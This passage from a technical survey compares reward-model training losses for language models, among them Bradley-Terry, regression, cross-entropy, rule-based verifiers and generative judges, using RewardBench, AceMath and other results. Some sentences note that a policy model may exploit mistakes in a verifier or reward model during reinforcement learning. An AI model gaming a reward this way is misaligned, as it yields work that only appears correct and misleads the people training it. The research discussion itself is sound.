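| Regression | 93.3 | 58.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Regression did better on every split, but its lead was largest on Chat (19.8 points) and smallest on Reasoning (8.7).

Ahrabian and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that stronger base models narrow the gap, which would explain the near tie at 70B. The gap averages 5 points for the nine models below 2 billion parameters and 16 points for the 21 models with 6 billion or more. It is 15.8 points for gemma-2-9b-it, which they name as an example of a strong model with a small gap. The trend may change between 10 and 70 billion parameters, but the results for these models give no sign of it.

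A likelier explanation is that many of the Bradley-Terry runs failed. They averaged only 73.5 on Chat, the easiest split, where Xie and colleagues' 2B model scored 95.3 with the same loss and about twelve times as many pairs. One pass over NVIDIA's pairs gives a model only about 106 updates, while two passes over the roughly 20,000 rated answers give it about 625. The NVIDIA team had the same imbalance, but a 70B model may need fewer updates to learn a usable score. Ahrabian and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry training was less stable and overfitted more. They picked checkpoints by accuracy on a small validation set, whereas the NVIDIA team picked them by RewardBench score, which would more often find a good checkpoint in an unstable run.

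In the 40-model study, regression also relied partly on preferences, because the team chose the attribute weights based on accuracy on preference pairs. The near tie at 70B involved the scaled loss, while the smaller models used only the plain loss.

Bradley-Terry seems to work well with more data. Skywork's 8B Llama model averaged 92.5 after training on 80,000 pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, while the Llama-3.1-8B model in this study reached 68.7 with Bradley-Terry and 83.2 with regression. The study is therefore good evidence for gathering ratings when a developer can collect only a few thousand comparisons, but it is weak evidence that regression is the better loss in general.

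### Ratings as a distribution

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps a fixed rating scale but trains on preferences. The reward model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using the language model's own probabilities for those digits. The chance that the chosen answer wins is then

$$P(c \succ r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s)\, P(s_r < s),$$

and the loss is $-\log P(c \succ r)$. Suppose the chosen answer has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, while the rejected answer is equally likely to be a 6 or a 3. An 8 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so the probability is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. For a 32B model, this loss beat Bradley-Terry by 1.1 to 2.1 points on each benchmark, though the paper does not break that comparison down by split.

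The paper does report separate category scores for a further step that adds coarse ratings. Answers get a label of good, normal or bad based on GPT-4o's scores, and people downgrade mathematics and code answers that fail a check against the known solution. Training then pushes each answer's probability towards the part of the scale that matches its label. Across four model sizes, adding the labels raised Chat-Hard scores by 0.2 to 3.1 points and lowered Reasoning scores by 5.7 to 11.6 points.

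The labels also raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on PPE Correctness, which tests how well a model chooses among 32 answers whose correctness can be checked. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes the mixed results to noisy labels on unverifiable tasks. That explanation does not fit the RewardBench scores, where the loss was concentrated in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. The labels may help more with varied sampled answers than with RewardBench's near-identical code pairs.

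## The case for scoring reasoning and chat by separate means

Ratings give a reward model more information than preferences do, but the model still produces its score in a single pass through the network. Some researchers doubt that any loss can make such a score reliable for both chat and reasoning. They argue that tone and clarity are visible on the surface of an answer, but checking whether it is correct takes work. InternLM2's developers used one reward model with a different system prompt for each kind of data. Others go further and check reasoning with a program, or with a model that writes out an analysis before giving a verdict.

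### Proxies for correctness

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain why a Bradley-Terry model might fail at reasoning. They treat the quality of an answer as a weighted sum $w^\top z$, where $z$ lists qualities such as accuracy, politeness and length, and $w$ gives the weight of each for the prompt. A preference label records which answer won but not which quality decided it, so the model has to infer the weights from patterns across many pairs. If most chosen answers in the data are detailed and polite, the model may reward detail and politeness on every prompt.

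Mathematics adds a second problem, because what matters most is whether the answer is correct, and checking that can require calculation. Wang and colleagues argue that a Bradley-Terry model can't reason well enough to do this and relies on proxies, such as how detailed the solution is. They conclude that the method suits only qualities that are visible on the surface and matter for nearly every prompt.

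They argue this point without testing it, and the evidence is mixed. The benchmarks do contain proxies. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* points out that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution often boxes its result, while the wrong one puts it after "# Answer". *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test with longer answers, found that most single-pass models reached only about 70% on mathematical reasoning and that generative models did better.

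However, Wang and colleagues' own results favour single-pass models at small sizes. Skywork's 8B model from 2024 averaged 68.7 over seven benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for Wang and colleagues' 7B generative model. (The paper prints 64.8, but the seven scores average 63.4.) Generative models gained more from size, and the 32B version reached 73.0, slightly above the 71.8 of a 70B single-pass model. Skywork-Reward-V2's high score on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs is also hard to explain by solution detail alone. Because a written solution shows its steps, a single-pass model may be able to spot a line that doesn't follow from the previous one without solving the problem itself. Bradley-Terry models plausibly learn proxies when the data allow it, but the claim that they cannot learn anything else is too strong.

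### Programs that check answers

One remedy is to take checkable tasks away from the reward model. For a mathematics problem $x$ with known answer $a(x)$, a program extracts the final answer from the solution $y$ and gives the reward

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer matches } a(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For code, a program called a verifier runs tests. A preference model scores responses that a program can't check. The best-known example of this split is DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers used rules to reward reasoning and reward models for answers to general prompts. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a verifier's score of 1 means the same thing for every problem.

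A verifier needs a known answer, though, and has to recognise that answer in other forms. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, which people can write in many equivalent ways. They collected 168 cases in which math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, disagreed with OpenAI's model o3. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of these cases. Since the set contains only disagreements, it does not show how often math-verify fails overall.

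Their training runs show how much the checker can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no post-training, on two sets of problems using three checkers. Before this training, the model averaged 13.3 over eight tests.

| Checker | Average after training on mostly short, numerical answers | Average after training on mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
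| general-verifier (1.5B model) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large language model) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made little difference for simple answers. For complex ones, training with general-verifier left the model worse than before, even though the verifier agreed with the human labels on 83% of the disputed cases. About one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, and the model may have exploited such mistakes during reinforcement learning. Some checkable tasks are therefore harder to check than others, and for the harder ones the best checker is itself a language model.

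### Judges that reason before scoring

A generative reward model writes out a judgement before it gives a score or verdict, so it can do some of the checking in text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained one, DeepSeek-GRM, from Google's Gemma-2-27B. Given a prompt and one or more answers, it first writes principles, the criteria that matter for that prompt. It then critiques the answers and gives each a whole-number score, normally from 1 to 10.

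In the first of two training stages, the team fine-tuned the model on judgements from an older DeepSeek model, which judged each item three times. They discarded judgements that favoured the wrong answer and dropped items that the older model got right all three times. The older model struggled to judge some items correctly, so they also sampled judgements with the right verdict in the prompt. In some of these, the model skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. The team kept 186,000 judgements in all and mixed them with about a million general instruction examples.

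The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 items. The model writes four judgements of each item. A judgement earns +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Training makes judgements that earn more than their group's average more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. When the penalty was too weak, the model tended to collapse on some kinds of test data, including RewardBench's Chat split.

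Repeated judgements of the same answers differ, so a developer can sample many judgements and add up the scores. The team also used cross-entropy to train a single-pass model that predicts whether a judgement is correct, and used it to discard the less reliable half of the judgements.

| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 94.1 | 78.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
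| Sum of 32 judgements | 95.5 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| 32 judgements, best half only | 95.3 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 90.4 |

Extra judgements helped most on Chat-Hard and Reasoning. But a Bradley-Terry model that the team trained from the same base on compatible data was better at both than a single generative judgement. The paper's tables appear to swap this model's split scores with those of another baseline. Either way, it scored at least 86.2 on Chat-Hard and 89.8 on Reasoning, and was much weaker on Safety.

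The results on PPE Correctness, which has checkable answers, fit less well with the idea that reasoning needs a generative judge. The Bradley-Terry model scored 66.7 and DeepSeek-GRM 59.8, or 63.2 with the best half of 32 judgements. On the benchmark's Python problems, the Bradley-Terry model scored 68.8 and DeepSeek-GRM 50.1, which is no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that single-pass models pick up hidden features of reasoning answers, while a generative judge needs strong reasoning skills to examine them properly. When the team gave DeepSeek-GRM the reference answer, its score rose from 59.8 to 91.6, so its main difficulty was finding the right answer rather than comparing answers with it.

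Stronger reasoning helps a judge in some categories but not all. When DeepSeek-R1 judged a sample of 300 RewardBench items, it scored 95.6 on Reasoning but 73.7 on Chat-Hard and 73.3 on Safety.

The more recent *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the judge focus on the differences that matter. It trains a model to list the differences between two answers, mark each as material or immaterial, turn the material ones into criteria, and judge both answers against those criteria. A much larger model wrote the training examples. When it drafted the criteria, it could read the list of differences but not the full answers, which made it harder to invent criteria that justified a first impression. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a judgement earns a reward only if its verdict is right, and the reward increases with how well its differences and criteria match the verified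 ones.

The 8B version scored 89.4 on RewardBench's Chat split, 82.6 on Chat-Hard, 86.0 on Safety and 86.2 on Reasoning. ArmoRM, a single-pass model of the same size, beats it by 7.5 points on Chat and 11.1 on Reasoning but trails by 5.8 on Chat-Hard. RM-Bench, where style can mislead, gives a different picture:

| Model (8B) | Type | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
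| RightDiff | Generative | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 | 76.1 |
| JudgeLRM | Generative | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| ArmoRM | Single-pass | 67.8 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 |

Both generative models beat ArmoRM by a wide margin on mathematics. Yet JudgeLRM, the best of the three at mathematics, is the worst at chat, so a model that reasons before judging can still be lopsided. ArmoRM is also an old baseline. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* provides better evidence for reasoning before scoring. In its comparison, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B, the same base as RightDiff, averages 82.6 on RM-Bench. The paper's own generative judge, also built on Qwen3-8B, reached 88.2 after training on only 20,000 pairs, while the Skywork model needed millions.

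A judge can reach the right verdict without sound reasoning, because with only two possible verdicts it can often guess correctly. Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with those that people had written for the same pairs. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a specialised 7B judge. They therefore trained their own judges to match the main points of human critiques as well as the verdicts. In a best-of-8 test on programming problems, a 7B judge trained on verdicts alone lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 75.0%, while one trained on both verdicts and critiques raised it to 86.0%. *R-Align* (2026) reports a related failure in which two generative judges had similar benchmark accuracy, but the performance of a language model trained with one of them collapsed on general, science, code and instruction-following tests.

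### Testing the division

Separate scoring assumes that mathematics needs a verifier and chat needs a reward model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by varying the prompts and the reward independently. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same reinforcement-learning recipe and 5,000 prompts in each run. The mathematics prompts were competition problems, and the chat prompts came from UltraFeedback. The verifier compared final answers with the reference, while the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored responses without a reference answer. Its developers had trained it with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which supposedly produces models that cannot judge correctness.

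In the mixed runs, half the prompts were mathematics and half were chat. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks in which another language model compares the answers with those of a baseline.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
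| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mixed, one reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, separate rewards | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Verifier on mathematics, then reward model on chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Reward model on chat, then verifier on mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

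The results supported the assumption for chat. Training with a verifier on mathematics left the AlpacaEval 2 score at 29.9, while training with the reward model on chat prompts raised it to 61.2. A second judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but the same ranking.

Mixing the mathematics and chat prompts under one reward model kept nearly all the MATH500 gain and added most of the gain on chat. Using a verifier for the mathematics half of the prompts raised MATH500 by another 2.4 points, or 12 problems, and AIME by 1.2 points, but lowered AlpacaEval 2 by 7.5 points. The single reward model did slightly better on OlympiadBench and the science questions of GPQA.

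Some of that trade-off may come from how Yin and colleagues combined the rewards. A verifier gives 0 or 1, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural scale, so the team divided the Bradley-Terry scores by 20 to bring the two closer together. The divisor affects how strongly the chat prompts influence training, so another value might have given a different balance. Training with the two rewards in sequence avoids this problem, and running the verifier stage first gave the best mathematics scores in the table along with a high Arena-Hard score. But each stage used 5,000 prompts, so these runs had twice as much training as the others.

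The results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, were similar. It scored 81.0 on MATH500 when trained on chat prompts with the reward model, and 82.4 when trained on mathematics with the verifier. On AIME, the reward model's version was ahead this time, by 15.7 to 13.5. Replacing the 8B reward model with 3B and 4B versions also made little difference to MATH500 scores. All three reward models came from the same series and had the same training data, so the study does not compare losses.

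Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode some aspects of correctness, but their results can be explained without this. Training with the reward model on chat prompts alone raised the MATH500 score almost as much as training with the verifier did, and about 1,000 chat prompts were enough to reach 76.4. The reward model can hardly have achieved this by catching errors in competition mathematics. More likely, training brought out abilities the base model already had. The run that used the reward model on mathematics prompts tests more directly whether it can recognise correct answers. That run came close to the verifier on MATH500, but on the harder OlympiadBench it raised the score only from 38.7 to 38.8, while the verifier raised it to 41.3. The runs were also short, with 60 rounds of training and answers of at most 3,072 tokens. Longer training would give the language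 model more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model.

### One judge for both kinds of task

Aggarwal and colleagues also score reasoning and chat the same way, but they replace both the Bradley-Terry model and the verifier. They first use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train a language model as a judge that reasons before it decides. The judge then compares several answers to each prompt, and its verdicts serve as the reward for training a second language model. They use the same procedure for mathematics with simple answers, problems whose answers are hard to check, and instruction following, where no reference answer exists.

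The paper reports that this method outperformed both single-pass reward models and rule-based verifiers across the three kinds of task. Judges trained on answers from the model they would score beat judges trained on other models' answers. They also beat GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that the team only prompted to act as a judge.

This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' result, because they tested mathematics mainly on problems with short answers, where Aggarwal and colleagues also found that the choice of checker mattered little. A reasoning judge can help more on problems whose answers a simple program cannot recognise.

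### The cost of a reasoned judgement

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* measures how long that reasoning takes, using a single 8B model that can judge with or without it. A verdict from the first word the model generates takes 0.12 seconds, and a reasoned verdict takes 27 seconds, about 230 times as long. Each of Yin and colleagues' one-stage runs scored about 61,000 answers. Judging them one at a time, with one verdict per answer, would take two hours at the faster speed and 19 days at the slower one. Processing many answers at once shortens both times, but Yin and colleagues completed an entire run in about three hours on eight GPUs, which would be difficult with reasoned verdicts.

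Drawing 32 judgements multiplies the computation again, though the judgements can run in parallel. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the inefficiency of generative models limits their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. Judges that only compare two answers need a further step to produce scores, such as the double-elimination tournament that Wang and colleagues ran among the answers to each prompt.

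A compromise is to reason only about uncertain cases. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* trains the quick verdict with a Bradley-Terry loss on the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. The model then reasons only if those probabilities are close together and it also assigns too much probability to other words. Across three benchmarks, this matched the accuracy of reasoning about every case (84.3 against 84.2) and cut the average time per case from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. It saved 44% of the time on RewardBench but only 9.5% on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) also uses a model's internal uncertainty to reduce the computation needed for generative judging.

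Reasoning can also make a correct quick verdict wrong. On JudgeBench, it did this to 18.1% of all verdicts, while correcting 25.7%. A perfect rule for choosing when to reason would have scored 90.3% on that benchmark, while the actual rule scored 73.0%.

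## When an absolute score target helps and when it misleads

Reasoned judgements are slow, so single-pass reward models remain in use and developers still have to choose a loss for them. Much of the theoretical dispute concerns a single formula that two teams used under different names. Liu and colleagues at Skywork called it cross-entropy and wrote it as on the left below. In the Eurus paper, Yuan and colleagues called it the direct-reward term and wrote it as on the right:

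$$-\log\sigma(r_c) - \log\bigl(1-\sigma(r_r)\bigr) \;=\; -\log\sigma(r_c) - \log\sigma(-r_r).$$

The two sides are equal because $1-\sigma(r) = \sigma(-r)$. The Eurus team credited this loss with better accuracy on reasoning pairs, while at Skywork it lowered the Chat score to 74.9. The teams applied the loss differently, but their labels also meant different things, which may matter more.

### Two prompts, four answers

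Suppose two answers to prompt A rate 8 and 7 on some quality scale, and two answers to prompt B rate 4 and 3.

| Answer | Worth | Label | Cross-entropy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 8 | Chosen | Above zero |
| A, second | 7 | Rejected | Below zero |
| B, first | 4 | Chosen | Above zero |
| B, second | 3 | Rejected | Below zero |

The four targets require the answer worth 7 to score below zero and the answer worth 4 to score above zero, so no score that rises with worth can meet them all. Bradley-Terry compares only 8 with 7 and 4 with 3, and any score that rises with worth orders both pairs correctly.

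The conflict weakens the signal even when it doesn't reverse the order. If an answer worth $v$ scores $a(v - 5.5)$, zero is halfway between the prompts. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest at $a \approx 0.24$, where each chosen answer scores only 0.24 higher than the rejected one, a predicted 56% chance of winning. The best $a$ is this small because a larger one would push the 7 and the 4 further onto the wrong side of zero. By contrast, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as $a$ grows.

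A large network could avoid the conflict by learning the typical quality of answers to each prompt and subtracting it. But the reward model sees one answer at a time, so it would have to guess how good the competing answer was. In general, the score that minimises cross-entropy is the log-odds of an answer's win rate. This score ranks answers to the same prompt correctly if they were all compared with similar sets of answers. Otherwise, an answer of quality 8 that was compared only with 9s can score below an answer of quality 4 that was compared only with 3s.

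Whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. If each prompt has a correct solution and a wrong one, a score above zero means "correct" for every prompt, and the best score is the log-odds that the solution is correct.

Many safety labels are also absolute, since complying with a harmful request is wrong whatever the other response is. Cross-entropy had the best Safety score of Skywork's eight losses, which fits this explanation, but it beat Bradley-Terry by only about 15 pairs.

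### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the ICLR version of their 2024 paper, defend pointwise classification on different grounds. They prove that, under smoothness conditions and with enough comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. But they consider this more than a developer needs. For picking the best answer, they ask only for order consistency: for any two answers with true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the learned scores $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ should satisfy

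$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0.$$

Nobody observes the true rewards, so Sun and colleagues prove a bound based on agreement with annotators. They assume that annotators order a pair correctly with probability $\xi$, which rises from one half towards 1 as the true gap widens. Suppose a reward model agrees with the annotators on at least a share $1 - \delta\epsilon$ of pairs, with $\epsilon$ below 0.15. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the size of the gap, it orders pairs with that gap correctly at a rate of at least

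$$(1-\epsilon)\,\xi^2 + \epsilon\,(1-\xi)^2.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the model must match 98% of the labels. If the annotators are also right 99% of the time, the bound guarantees 88% accuracy.

The guarantee requires cleaner labels than chat usually offers. The reward model's required agreement with fresh labels is always above 85%, and it can't agree with them more often than the annotators are right. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so if their errors were independent, they were right at most 84% of the time. Labels from a test suite could meet the condition more easily.

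The step from ordering to classification is a union bound. If a classifier puts the chosen answer above zero and the rejected answer below it, the order must be right. A misordered pair therefore contains at least one misclassified answer, so

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \le P(\text{chosen answer misclassified}) + P(\text{rejected answer misclassified}).$$

A developer can thus treat every answer as a separate example, train any standard classifier, and use its log-odds as the reward. Good classification guarantees good ranking, but a model can rank perfectly and still classify badly, and chat data make this more likely. In the two-prompt example, scores centred at 5.5 misclassify half the chosen answers and half the rejected ones, so the right-hand side of the bound is 1, even though the scores order both pairs correctly.

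### Twelve thousand runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without further fine-tuning) and Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless conversations. To reduce computation, they trained small neural networks on fixed numerical representations of the answers. They also tried LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, as a classifier. They used existing reward models instead of annotators to label the answers, so that they could control the error rate. They then used each new reward model to choose among 500 answers to a prompt and measured how much the choice improved on the original language model.

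The classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry. With 40,000 comparisons and label error rates from 5% to 38%, they lost less accuracy as the labels got worse, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In another test, the classifiers won at every size tested from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, but the labels were fairly noisy, at the third-worst of six quality settings.

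This result is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the Eurus argument. Checked solutions have clean labels, and the pairwise loss did better when labels were clean. But the comparison is indirect, because neither dataset tests mathematics or code.

The results also seem to conflict with Skywork's poor Chat score for cross-entropy, possibly because Sun and colleagues drew both answers in a pair at random from the same language model. Each answer to a prompt was then compared against a similar set of answers, the condition under which log-odds of winning give the right order. Skywork mixed pairs from several sources and tested on answers from different models. It also fine-tuned a whole 27B network, so the difference may have other causes.

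Sun and colleagues propose another way to make scores comparable between prompts, which is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. In the example above, comparing A's 7 with B's 4 would train a Bradley-Terry model to score the 7 higher, without a fixed zero. Such comparisons improved the reward models in their experiments, most of all when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. A reward model can easily label these pairs, but people may find it much harder to judge whether a good poem is better than a mediocre proof.

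### When pairing provably helps

*Pointwise or Pairwise* studies a case in which the developer has a numerical reward for every answer and can choose what to fit. Value regression fits each reward directly. Value difference regression fits the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. For a scoring function $f$ and answers $a$ and $a'$ to prompt $x$ with observed rewards $s$ and $s'$, the losses are

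$$\bigl(f(x,a) - s\bigr)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl([f(x,a) - f(x,a')] - [s - s']\bigr)^2.$$

The central assumption in *Pointwise or Pairwise* is that the true reward has two parts,

$$r^*(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b^*(x).$$

The model can represent $f^*$, which depends on the answer, but it may be unable to represent $b^*$, a level shared by all answers to a prompt. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt removes $b^*$.

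Suppose a reward model can detect only whether an answer is careful. Careful answers score one point higher than careless ones on both prompts, with 8 against 7 on prompt A and 4 against 3 on prompt B. If one in ten answers is careful on A and nine in ten are on B, careful answers average 4.4 across the two prompts and careless ones average 6.6. Value regression therefore gives careless answers a reward 2.2 points higher, while regression on differences recovers the correct one-point advantage for careful answers.

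The first theorem covers a finite set of candidate scoring functions. It bounds the squared error after subtracting each prompt's average, so only errors in comparisons within a prompt count. Let $n$ be the number of prompts and $N$ the total number of answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{values: } \varepsilon + \frac{F^2 + FR}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{differences: } \frac{F^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}.$$

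Here $F$ is the largest score a candidate function can give, $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the rewards. The term $\varepsilon$ is the smallest squared error any candidate can achieve on the full reward, including the prompt level. More data does not reduce $\varepsilon$, and the bound for differences does not include it. The $FR$ term also shrinks faster in the bound for differences, because it decreases with the number of answers as well as the number of prompts.

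A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method performs better, so a second theorem gives a case where difference regression does perform better. As prompts are added, value regression keeps choosing worse answers, while the probability that difference regression makes the best choices rapidly approaches 1.

For linear scoring functions, neither method always has the better bound. Differences still remove the prompt level, but they can carry little information if the answers to a prompt rarely differ in the quality that matters. If a prompt has two kinds of answer and one appears 1% of the time, most pairs contain two answers of the same kind and give no information about which kind is better. By the paper's formula, one term in the bound is about 13 times as large for differences as for values, although that term shrinks with the square of the amount of data.

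The theorems cover squared errors, and the paper leaves Bradley-Terry's logistic loss as an open question, so they apply to this dispute only by analogy. The condition for pairing to help is plausible in chat, where some prompts attract higher ratings than others for reasons unrelated to the answer. Cross-entropy on preference labels creates a similar problem, because its target resembles the answer's worth minus the typical worth for that prompt, and the model has to learn that typical worth too.

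Correctness labels have no arbitrary level, but differences in difficulty between problems can have a similar effect. A reward model that cannot fully check a solution can still lower its cross-entropy by recognising hard problems and scoring all their solutions low, which doesn't help it choose among solutions to one problem. However, a pointwise loss can also learn from problems on which the sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, and these provide no pairs. Objective labels should therefore reduce the advantage of pairwise training, and pointwise training may be better where pairs are scarce.

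The paper's experiments fit this general picture. In a simulation where informative pairs were rare, value regression did slightly better than training on differences when there was no prompt level, and much worse when the level was large. Another test used 1,000 responses from a 3B Llama model to each of 1,000 prompts, with rewards from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rewarded responses per prompt, linear scorers trained on differences chose better responses than those trained on values in all three cases. At 512, they cut the shortfall from the best available response by 9.7% to 24.0%. Preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, far fewer than 64. The test also favoured differences because two of the three reward models were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary level for each prompt.

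A small mathematics experiment did use the Bradley-Terry loss. Search guided by reward models trained on pairs of reasoning steps found 16 correct answers out of 100, compared with 15 for models trained on the steps' values. With a slightly larger network on top, the pair-trained models got 13 and the value-trained models got 10. Each result comes from one search, so differences of one and three problems don't show which objective is better.

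### Checked answers in AceMath

NVIDIA's *AceMath* provides a much larger test on mathematics. The team collected solutions, mostly from 14 language models, to about 356,000 problems and marked them by comparing their final answers with reference answers written mainly by GPT-4o-mini. The marking program sometimes rejected correct answers in an unusual format. To limit these errors, the team ranked the solutions with an existing reward model, then sampled solutions marked correct from the top of the ranking and solutions marked incorrect from the bottom. Each problem contributed six solutions, $k$ of them correct.

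The standard loss in *AceMath* is a list-wise form of Bradley-Terry, which averages the usual loss over every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution:

$$L = -\frac{1}{k(6-k)} \sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \log\sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

If three of six solutions are correct, their scores yield nine pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Training on each pair separately gave almost the same accuracy but took 3.7 times as long, because the network processed the same solutions repeatedly.

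In the test, each reward model chose among eight solutions drawn from a pool of 64 that eight language models had written. The figures are averages over seven sets of problems and 100 random draws.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64.95 |
| 7B, list-wise Bradley-Terry | 67.41 |
| 7B, pairwise Bradley-Terry | 67.33 |
| 7B, cross-entropy | 66.93 |
| 7B, squared error | 66.79 |
| 72B, list-wise Bradley-Terry | 69.53 |
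| 72B, cross-entropy | 68.66 |
| A correct answer is among the 8 | 77.21 |

Cross-entropy trailed by 0.5 points at 7B and 0.9 at 72B, about a fifth of the gain over majority voting at both sizes. Starting the 7B model from a different language model had the same effect as switching to cross-entropy. The 100 draws reduce the noise from sampling solutions, but not the noise from training each reward model only once. Even so, the pointwise loss did slightly worse at both sizes in a setting that had every condition that should favor it according to the Eurus argument.

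### The Eurus group's own comparison

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, a later paper from the Eurus group, compares losses for implicit rewards and supports the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues had each reward model choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions that three language models had written for MATH500 problems. They also tested how well the trained reward models could solve the problems themselves. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved 45.2%.

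| Loss | Average accuracy when choosing | Choosing among 64 solutions by a 70B model | Accuracy when solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (pairwise) | 50.4 | 72.2 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 71.6 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy, balanced within each problem | 49.0 | 72.0 | Not reported |
| Cross-entropy, all solutions | 48.4 | 67.2 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 67.2 | 46.6 |

DPO, which uses the Bradley-Terry loss, chose best on average. The two cross-entropy rows are consistent with the concern about difficulty. When each problem has equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, a model can no longer lower its loss by recognising hard problems. Balancing the solutions this way raised accuracy on the 70B model's solutions by almost five points, close to DPO's level. Balancing only the dataset as a whole lowered the average to 47.8, so the benefit came from balance within problems. Balanced training did not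 help in every case. With 64 solutions from the weakest of the three language models, it scored 26.2, compared with 28.0 for unbalanced training.

The original Eurus hypothesis was about models that write solutions, so the last column is relevant to it. Cross-entropy pushes the implicit reward of correct solutions above zero, yet the model's own accuracy fell from 45.2% to 28.6%, almost as far as under DPO. A positive target for correct solutions was not enough here to preserve the model's ability to produce them. However, Yuan and colleagues chose the training settings for scoring, and a run tuned for solving might do better.

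These results and AceMath's don't support the hypothesis that absolute targets suit reasoning better than margins. They don't refute the Eurus loss either, because both replaced the pairwise loss rather than adding cross-entropy to it. In the Eurus paper, the direct-reward term alone scored 84.2 on RewardBench's Reasoning split, compared with 77.5 for Bradley-Terry alone and 87.0 for the two together, but its gain over Bradley-Terry nearly disappeared in best-of-16.

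Cross-entropy did have an advantage in the later study because it can learn from single solutions. It improved the choice of answers even when trained on one solution per problem, whereas DPO had too little to learn from with two, since both were often right or both wrong.

Cross-entropy's second advantage was in combination with majority voting, which pools the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer. This voting depends on the level of the scores. Suppose one solution reaches answer X with a score of 3, and three solutions reach answer Y with scores of 0.5 each. If the scores are added, X wins by 3 to 1.5. Adding 1 to every score leaves the ranking of the solutions unchanged, but Y now wins by 4.5 to 4. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which answer wins, whereas cross-entropy fixes the level of the scores. Cross-entropy and KTO,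 which also has a reference point, gained the most from voting.

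## Whether training for reasoning costs chat ability

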